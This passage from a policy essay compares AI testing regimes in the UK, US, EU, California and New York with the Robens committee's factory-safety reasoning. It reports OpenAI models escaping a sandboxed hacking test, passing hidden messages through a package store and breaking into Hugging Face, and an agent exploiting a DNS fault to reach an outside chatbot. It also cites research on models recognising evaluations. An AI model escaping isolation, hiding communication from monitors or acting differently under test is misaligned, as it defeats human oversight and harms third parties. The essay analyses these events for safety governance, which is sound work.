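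The label may not fit. The order disclaims licensing, and OpenAI agreed to the limited launch. The government used its existing export-control powers against particular models it considered dangerous. Conner himself accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. He wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with public disclosure and court review.

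I would call it an undeclared veto, since the government can stop a release without having promised to approve one. But it affected GPT-5.6 much as a licence would have, because the model's general release waited 12 days for the government's agreement. The two episodes do not show that every later model needed permission. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (October 2026) includes among the uncertainties which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does stop them, the British institute could lose early access to most of the models it was set up to test.

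With a formal licence, a developer would at least know what it had to prove. Under the present arrangement, a company can't tell whether a "green light" means that officials think the model is safe, have finished looking at it, or have no further objection for now. In September, Trump asked the leading companies to undertake "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. According to ABC News, the administration has not said how it will monitor whether they do.

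### The European Union's duties on developers

The European Union relies on legal duties that apply whether or not a government tests the model. Its AI Act puts extra obligations on models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause serious harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, though the developer can contest this.

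Article 55 requires these developers to evaluate their models and to "assess and mitigate" the systemic risks. The evaluation must include deliberate attempts to make the models misbehave. Developers must also protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. These duties mostly set goals. The Act requires testing with up-to-date methods, but does not list the dangerous questions a developer must ask a model or the score that makes a model acceptable.

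A code of practice published in July 2025 fills in much of the detail. A developer that signs its safety chapter has to write a framework explaining how it will judge and control risks, and send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each new model. The developer must consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control and harmful manipulation. It must also normally bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find anyone qualified.

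The code is voluntary, but companies must still meet the duties behind it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused. A company that does not sign has to show the Commission that it complies with the Act in another way, much like a British firm that departs from an approved code.

Developers can release a model without the Commission's approval, but since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, test a model itself or through experts, and fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine a developer that refuses. Before then, the Commission had to rely more on negotiation. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reported that on 1 June the Commission confirmed an agreement with Anthropic for access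 to Mythos.

The duty to report accidents has a gap because the Act defines a serious incident for an AI system, meaning a model set up for some use, but not for a model by itself. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that the reporting duty depends entirely on this missing definition. Suppose a company builds a customer-service tool on another company's model, and a criminal uses the tool to break into a hospital. It may be unclear whether the model's developer has had a serious incident or whether only the company that built the tool has. The code helps by setting deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the kind of harm, but a developer still has to decide whether an event counts as a serious incident.

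### California and New York

American states passed almost 150 laws about AI in 2025, by Curl and Rozenshtein's count in *Mapping AI Policy* (2026). Two of that year's measures deal directly with catastrophic risks from frontier models.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires disclosure. It places the most duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, protect their models from theft and decide whether to go ahead. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

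When such a developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part, though the law does not require it to use any. It must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. It must also send the office regular summaries of its assessments of the risks from using its models internally.

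SB 53 penalises a large developer that does not follow its own published framework, but no official has to accept the framework first. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a company to promise as little as possible, since a vague promise is harder to break. Publication discourages this somewhat, because employees, journalists and competitors can see how little the company has promised, and the law protects employees who report serious dangers.

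SB 1047, a stronger California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm and to hire independent auditors every year. SB 53 dropped both requirements.

New York followed a similar path. The legislature's original version of the RAISE Act would have banned developers from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that removed the ban and brought the text close to California's. When the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, large developers will have to publish and follow their frameworks, report safety incidents within 72 hours, and deal with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

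For a developer with $10 billion in annual turnover, the maximum European penalty would be $300 million. California can seek up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company of that size could easily treat a state penalty as a cost of doing business, though it might care more about the publicity.

### Who tests, who decides and who answers for harm

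| Regime | Main requirement | Who tests | Who decides on release | What the developer may face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | none; access is voluntary | the institute | the developer | ordinary claims for damages |
| US order of June 2026 | none on paper; access is voluntary | the government, led by the NSA on hacking | the developer on paper, but the government intervened in June | ordinary claims; the order does not mention liability |
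| EU AI Act and code | goals in the Act, more detailed steps in the code | the developer, usually with outside evaluators under the code; the Commission can also test | the developer, but the Commission can act afterwards | fines of up to 3% of turnover, and claims for damages |
| California's SB 53 | disclosure of the developer's own framework, which it must follow | the developer | the developer | up to $1 million per violation, and claims for damages |
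| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | much the same as California | the developer | the developer | up to $1 million, then $3 million, and claims for damages |

None of these regimes makes the government liable for harm because it tested a model, or excuses a developer because its model did well. But a developer sued for negligence could point out in its defence that government experts had looked for the same danger and not found it. The claimant could answer that the experts had only a few days and tested for something else, but would have trouble proving this if the results were secret.

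Courts have had little chance to decide how ordinary liability applies to these models. Under a California law in force since January 2026, a company that developed or used an AI system cannot defend itself by saying that the system caused the harm autonomously. In Europe, a revised directive on defective products explicitly covers software, including AI, and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Injured people will have to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the developer was careless. The developer can escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, and it might well cite a government test as evidence.

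## How far the apathy diagnosis fits government AI testing

A developer that can cite a government test in court may also have relied on it when deciding to release the model. The Robens committee had a similar worry about licensing. But its main argument was about the effect of a mass of detailed law on a whole country, which is much harder to apply to AI.

Lorna Woods and William Perrin based a plan for regulating social media on the 1974 Act, and OpenAI compares its new safety documents with those of aviation and nuclear power. But the step-by-step comparison between the committee's argument and AI testing is an inference from the two histories, and neither the committee nor the developers made it.

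### Few rules and few sites

The committee argued that too much law had made industry apathetic about safety, but AI developers face far fewer regulations than British factories did. The part of the EU's AI Act on general-purpose models has six articles, and the laws of California and New York mainly require disclosure. With so few rules, engineers cannot have learned from them to leave safety to the state.

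Some developers' precautions also came before government testing. Anthropic published its policy on dangerous capabilities in September 2023, two months before Britain founded its institute. Other developers do seem to neglect safety. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. The grades do not show why, but the cause can hardly be decades of inspection, which these companies have not had.

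The committee's complaint about the volume of law does not yet apply to AI. It may eventually apply if legislators respond to each incident with a rule aimed at that incident, as Parliament did with factories.

Frontier developers also have far more contact with the state than ordinary factories did, since government specialists may test several of a developer's models in one year. This makes developers more like Britain's few, closely watched nuclear sites. The committee's practical objection to more frequent visits was that there were too many workplaces, which does not apply to a handful of companies.

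However, close contact makes one form of the committee's worry more plausible. A developer that gets a government report before each major release has more reason to think somebody else is looking after safety than a factory manager who saw an inspector every four years. The danger that outside checks will crowd out a company's own safety work could therefore be greater at a few well-tested developers than it was in ordinary factories.

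### Where the argument fits better

The committee's complaint that technology outruns written rules fits AI very well. The Robens Report quotes the Chief Inspector of Factories, who wrote in 1970 that his inspectors now dealt with an industrial system where "virtually anything is possible". Factory regulations took an average of five years to make. At that pace, a rule that officials began drafting when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 would take effect in November 2027.

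An incident at OpenAI shows how hard it would be to write the right rule in advance. In July 2026 the company's models got out of a supposedly isolated test of their hacking ability and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other people. According to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, the models left each other messages by writing files to an internal store of software packages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and they reached the internet through the same store. An official writing rules for AI companies in 2025 would probably not have thought to forbid messages in a package store, but a general duty to keep dangerous models isolated would have covered what happened.

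The developer also usually knows the most about its model. One of OpenAI's monitoring systems inspects a model's internal activity as it produces each word or part of a word, and passes anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. Outside testers often see only the model's answers. But governments know more than developers about a few subjects. American nuclear weapons officials have tested Anthropic's models for dangerous nuclear knowledge since 2024. A private company could not easily write such a test alone, because much of the subject is secret.

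AI developers experience severe accidents even more rarely than factory managers did. No frontier model is known to have caused a disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha, so a developer with weak precautions may have the same clean record as one with strong precautions. The Robens Report mentions a partial remedy, which is to study all mishaps, including those that hurt nobody. The American safety expert H. W. Heinrich had argued for this since 1931, on the grounds that firms saw only a fraction of the problem when they studied injuries (48).

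AI developers are well placed to follow this advice because they can record what their models do and search the records automatically. OpenAI lets any employee propose an incident for publication, and says it looks for incidents without waiting for staff to report them. But small mishaps are a useful warning only if large ones begin the same way. If a model breaks a rule to finish a coding task, engineers may learn very little from that about whether a terrorist could use it to design a virus.

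People may also read a good government result as permission, as the talk of a "green light" for GPT-5.6 suggests. The British institute's disclaimers may do little to prevent this inside a company, where anyone who wants to launch next week can say that the government found nothing serious.

Outside regulation of AI has severe practical limits, as the committee concluded about factories, but for a different reason. A government could afford enough specialists for every frontier developer, but nobody can test every situation in which people will use a model. Fazl Barez of Oxford University makes this point in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, published in September 2026. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's adds that tests of a single agent cannot always predict how a group of agents will behave. These limits are a reason to keep monitoring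 models in use, but they don't justify leaving the testing to developers, whose own tests have the same limits.

### Whether developers and the public want the same thing

The Robens committee thought that employers and workers had much the same interest in safety. Critics doubted this even of factories. Many of the people at risk from AI are outside the companies that develop it. Hugging Face did not agree to take part in OpenAI's test and could not make OpenAI isolate its models better. Its position was closer to that of people living beside a gas depot than to that of workers on a safety committee, and the Robens committee relied on the state to protect such neighbours.

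Developers sometimes put safety ahead of speed. After the July incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful attempts) for two weeks on the models it planned to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the new security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". In September the company also shelved a new model that fell short in safety tests.

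But precautions cost money, which gives less careful competitors an advantage. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing power needed for the work it monitors. A developer that spends $500 million on such work would pay another $100 million to monitor it, while a rival that skipped the monitoring could spend that money on a better model. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports the company's argument that a developer that holds back alone can fall behind. OpenAI wants all developers to show that they have adequate safeguards before they pass agreed thresholds.

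A developer can sincerely want to be safe and still need a rule that binds its rivals. The Robens committee recognised this problem in the case of noise. OpenAI says it supports mandatory national safety requirements, as well as California bills on independent assessments and standards for AI auditors. But a company can easily come to favour the rules that suit it best, so this support is not a reason to let developers write them. Denis Newman-Griffis of Sheffield University told the Science Media Centre that governments should lead.

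### When a penalty comes too late

Fines and damages work best when a firm can pay for the harm it might cause. Suppose a release has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion, so a $200 million precaution that removes the risk is worthwhile for society. But if the developer has only $100 billion to lose, its own expected loss is $100 million, and the precaution costs it more than it saves. The economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in a 1986 paper. It is worst for the largest disasters, which people most want to prevent.

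Money also cannot undo some kinds of harm. If someone steals a model's weights, the numbers that contain what it has learned, they can copy them indefinitely, and no court can get every copy back.

A regulator can enforce goal-setting duties before an accident happens, though. In 1993 the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction of the Science Museum in London under the 1974 Act for exposing the public to a risk from legionella bacteria in its air-conditioning system. The prosecution did not have to prove that anybody had inhaled the bacteria. A similar law could penalise a developer for running a dangerous model without proper isolation, even if the model had done no damage. But a regulator would have to look inside the company to find the fault, because no accident would draw attention to it.

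### How much effort a test can displace

An example with invented numbers can show how far a developer's effort would have to fall before government testing did more harm than good. Suppose a model has 100 equally dangerous flaws, and the developer finds and fixes 80. Government testers have a 50 per cent chance of finding each remaining flaw, regardless of whether the developer could have found it. They catch 10 of the remaining 20, and the other 10 reach the public.

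Suppose the developer relaxes because it knows the government will check. If the developer catches a share *d* of the flaws and the state independently catches a share *s*, both miss a share (1 − *d*) × (1 − *s*). With *s* at 50 per cent, the number of missed flaws returns to 20 when (1 − *d*) × 0.5 = 0.2, which gives *d* = 0.6. Government testing therefore leads to more missed flaws only if the developer's own detection rate falls below 60 per cent.

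| Situation | Flaws the developer finds | Further flaws the state finds | Flaws missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No government test | 80 | 0 | 20 |
| Independent test, same effort by the developer | 80 | 10 | 10 |
| Independent test, developer relaxes somewhat | 70 | 15 | 15 |
| Independent test, developer relaxes to the break-even point | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| Independent test, developer relaxes further | 50 | 25 | 25 |
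| Test finds only obvious flaws, same effort by the developer | 80 | 0 | 20 |
| Test finds only obvious flaws, developer neglects subtle ones | 70 | 0 | 30 |

The last two rows describe a state test that still finds 50 flaws, but only obvious ones that the developer finds too. The test adds nothing if the developer keeps working as before. If the developer then looks less hard for subtle flaws, every extra one it misses reaches the public, so any fall in this effort is a net loss. (If it neglected only the obvious flaws, the state would catch them and the total would stay the same. But a company that cuts back will probably drop the slow and difficult work first.)

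A superficial government test that everybody trusts could also be worse than no test, even if it reduces the developer's own effort only slightly. If the government independently caught just 10 per cent of the flaws, the public would be worse off once the share caught by the developer fell below about 78 per cent.

The example assumes that the developer fixes every flaw anyone finds, which is not always true. It also leaves out the possibility that testing makes developers try harder. If the prospect of an embarrassing government report raised the developer's rate to 90 per cent, only five flaws would get through. Studies of workplace inspections give some reason to hope for this, but they mostly concern businesses that inspectors could order to make changes.

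No well-known study has measured whether outside testing leads AI developers to do less of their own. The Future of Life Institute ranks OpenAI first for risk assessment because of its broad evaluations and its varied use of outside testers, so internal and external testing can at least grow together. But a careful company may do more of both, and its grade cannot show how much testing it would have done without the outsiders. A good study would be difficult because there are few frontier developers and they keep many details of their safety work private. A government could randomly choose which dangers to test in each new model, tell the developer early, and see whether the developer did less of its own work on those dangers than on the others.

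### Proposals for goals, safety cases and binding tests

Schuett and colleagues' *From Principles to Rules* (2024), which appeared before most current AI laws took effect, compared goals, which it called principles, with detailed rules. The paper argued that rules are clearer and easier to enforce, but go out of date and encourage box-ticking. It applied this reasoning to nine safety practices, including evaluations, security and information sharing, and considered how specific each requirement should be and who should write it.

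Schuett and colleagues recommended starting with principles because people understood the risks poorly and developers were in the best position to invent precautions. They expected the law to become more specific as knowledge improved, whereas British factory law had started with specific rules and moved towards general duties. They also wanted regulators to supervise developers closely and urgently build expertise. Like the Robens committee, they wanted a legal framework around companies' own efforts.

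*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, shows what a safety case for an AI model might contain. In it, a hypothetical developer hires experts to attack its safeguards and measures how much work it takes to get past them. The developer then estimates how many would-be criminals would give up at that level of difficulty, and how much harm the rest could do. It repeats the estimate after release and strengthens the safeguards if the risk rises.

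In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), Marie Buhl and colleagues at the British institute considered a harder problem, a model that does research inside an AI company and might secretly sabotage it. The developer would train the model in debates that reward exposing false claims. It would then have to show that the training had worked, that good debaters are mostly honest, that the model stays honest in use, and that the company could tolerate a few errors. The paper lists problems that researchers must solve before this argument would be convincing. Nobody yet has a test of a model's honesty as reliable as an oil company's test of whether a valve closes.

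OpenAI has begun to adopt the idea. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be full safety cases, which the company calls an "aspirational north star". The company admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings new complexity. Its guidelines cover technical safeguards, operations and incident investigations.

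These documents cover a model's training as well as its later use, which matters because a model can do damage before anyone releases it. But OpenAI judges its own documents, whereas a North Sea operator must convince HSE. Without a sceptical reader, a company may write its case to support a decision it has already made, as happened with the Nimrod aircraft.

Supporters of binding outside checks want someone other than the developer to have the power to refuse a model's release. In *Safe before sale* (2023), a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop drew on American drug regulation to propose that developers should have to prove their models' safety to a regulator at several stages before release. Barez welcomed OpenAI's decision to shelve its model, but told the Science Media Centre that such decisions should not depend only on a company's voluntary process.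 Baronchelli thought developers should not release models that had failed their safety tests, just as carmakers should not sell cars whose brakes sometimes fail.

This position is compatible with accepting that the developer knows its model best. A drug company, for example, runs its own trials, and the regulator examines the evidence and can ask for more. Many people on both sides could therefore agree that the developer should write the safety case and outsiders should test its claims. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for stronger public institutions to evaluate models before release and support independent assessments. The two sides disagree about whether a developer can go ahead when the outsiders are not satisfied.

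### The duty of care for online platforms

Woods and Perrin (2019), in *Online harm reduction*, proposed a more recent goal-setting duty for technology companies, in which Parliament would make social media platforms protect people from reasonably foreseeable harm. They pointed out that the duties in the 1974 Act still worked well after 45 years. They treated a platform as a public space designed by its owner, who was therefore responsible for making the design safe. The Carnegie UK Trust's *Trust Welcomes Online Harms White Paper* contrasts this focus on safe systems with relying on victims to complain.

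They did not expect companies to improve without supervision. A regulator would agree with the companies, users and victims on tests for harm, then run the tests. If the results were bad, the company would have to spend money on improvements, and the regulator would test again. It could impose large fines if harm did not fall or the company refused to cooperate.

In this plan, a test measures progress and does not give the company permission to operate. Developers could use the same cycle for common problems, such as models that help with fraud. Bullying happens often enough for a regulator to measure it every few months, but a regulator cannot wait to see whether a new safeguard reduces the number of engineered pandemics.

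Parliament passed the Online Safety Act 2023, which replaced the single broad duty with a set of more specific ones. Companies must assess their risks, and Ofcom, the communications regulator, writes codes of practice. Under the Act, a company that carries out the measures a code recommends for a duty is treated as complying with that duty. The Online Safety Act Network, a group that Woods advises, has complained that a company can therefore find a risk that the code does not address and do nothing about it.

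This protection goes further than the 1974 Act, under which following an approved code does not guarantee an acquittal. It shares some of the weakness of a pass mark in an AI test, because the company has good reason to satisfy the regulator's list and much less reason to act on what it has learned about its own product.

### What happened at OpenAI in 2026

The July incident is a useful test of whether a developer can be relied on to control its own risks. OpenAI had safety specialists, a published safety framework and a system for monitoring its models. But it concentrated the monitoring on the internal uses and training runs it considered most dangerous, and did not monitor all the work in which models used tools. The models escaped during a safety evaluation. OpenAI says they had reduced safeguards so that it could test their hacking ability fully.

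There is no evidence that OpenAI left this gap because it expected the government to fill it. The company seems to have misjudged where the danger was while trying to measure it, so apathy in the Robens committee's sense does not describe this very well. A firm can take responsibility seriously and still be wrong, which is a reason to have an outsider question its assumptions.

A government test before release would probably not have helped either. According to 日本時事新聞, the main model involved was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, so officials who tested only upcoming products would not have seen it. To see it, they would have had to examine how OpenAI ran its laboratory.

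The incident also raised doubts about whether OpenAI would follow its own rules. In its safety framework, the company had promised to "halt further development" of a model with critical hacking ability until it had specified strong enough safeguards. Fortune (2026) reported that some experts thought the July models might already have had that ability. On 7 August OpenAI decided that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, might have it too. The company kept its largest planned training run on hold, but allowed some work on Astra to continue under its strictest security controls.

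OpenAI could argue that those controls were the safeguards its framework required, but no outsider had to agree before the work continued.

The new monitoring worked better in September. On 20 September an agent training on a search task found a fault in the system that translates internet names into addresses, and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitor detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. But OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the work, although it had said in August that staff should pause an activity if they could not rule out a serious breach within 30 minutes. The company then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent barriers.

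OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the arrangements that followed. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from isolated research to use by staff, and another before public release. During research, OpenAI relies mostly on isolation and monitoring because it does not yet trust training alone to make a model behave. A central control system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if the researcher's own program has no stop function.

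OpenAI made these substantial improvements itself. It has also replayed some earlier cases of misbehaviour with new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. However, it replayed only a small set of known cases, and known kinds of misbehaviour are easier to catch than new ones.

The outside research organisations METR and Redwood Research also published their own investigations of the July incident. In November OpenAI announced that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would assess its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes procedures for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest, talking to employees and publishing results. Working inside the company could reveal much more than a short test of a finished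 model. But this is a voluntary pilot, and other developers may choose not to copy it.

OpenAI's experience gives little support to relying on a developer alone, even one that spends heavily on safety, or on a government test of the finished model. The July failure was in how the company ran its research, and an outside check would have needed access to that research to find it.

### What a test result is for

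Whether government testing weakens a developer's effort on safety probably depends on how the developer has to use the result. If a certain score allows a release, the developer has a reason to aim for that score and stop. If the result is only one piece of evidence in the developer's own safety case, the developer must explain what the government tested, whether the findings apply to the final version of the model, and how it dealt with the dangers the test left out.

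A test can still have consequences without certifying safety. An older car in Britain needs to pass an annual MOT test, but its owner can still commit an offence by driving it in a dangerous condition the next day. A government could similarly block a model's release after a bad result without treating a good result as permission to release it. The developer would then need its own reasons for thinking the model was safe.

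A predictable test is easier for a company to pass without making its product safer. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise the official emissions test and pollute less during it. On the road, some produced up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. An AI model might behave differently in a test even if its developer did not intend this. Joe Needham and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), asked models to distinguish records of tests from records of ordinary use. Given one of each, the best model would have picked out the test about 83 per cent of the time.

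A developer cannot fix a fault or challenge a mistaken result if officials refuse to explain how they tested its system. A reasonable compromise would be for the government to publish the dangers it cares about, keep the exact questions secret, change some of the methods each time, and give the developer the details of any fault afterwards. The developer would then have to work on every published danger, because it could not predict which ones the testers would examine most closely.

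Somebody must also sign off on releasing the model. The Robens Report recommended one accountable director in every firm. The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* describes an internal advisory group that recommends safeguards, leaders who accept or reject its advice, and a board committee that oversees them. If a release goes badly, each could blame the others.

A law could require one named executive to sign a statement explaining why the release is acceptable and what the government's test did not cover. Woods and Perrin suggested making directors of online platforms personally liable to fines. Similar liability for AI executives would give the signature more weight. Government testers should sign only an account of what they tested and found. If they also approved the release, the executive and the officials could each assume that the other had made the decisive check, much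 as the firms at Grenfell Tower did.
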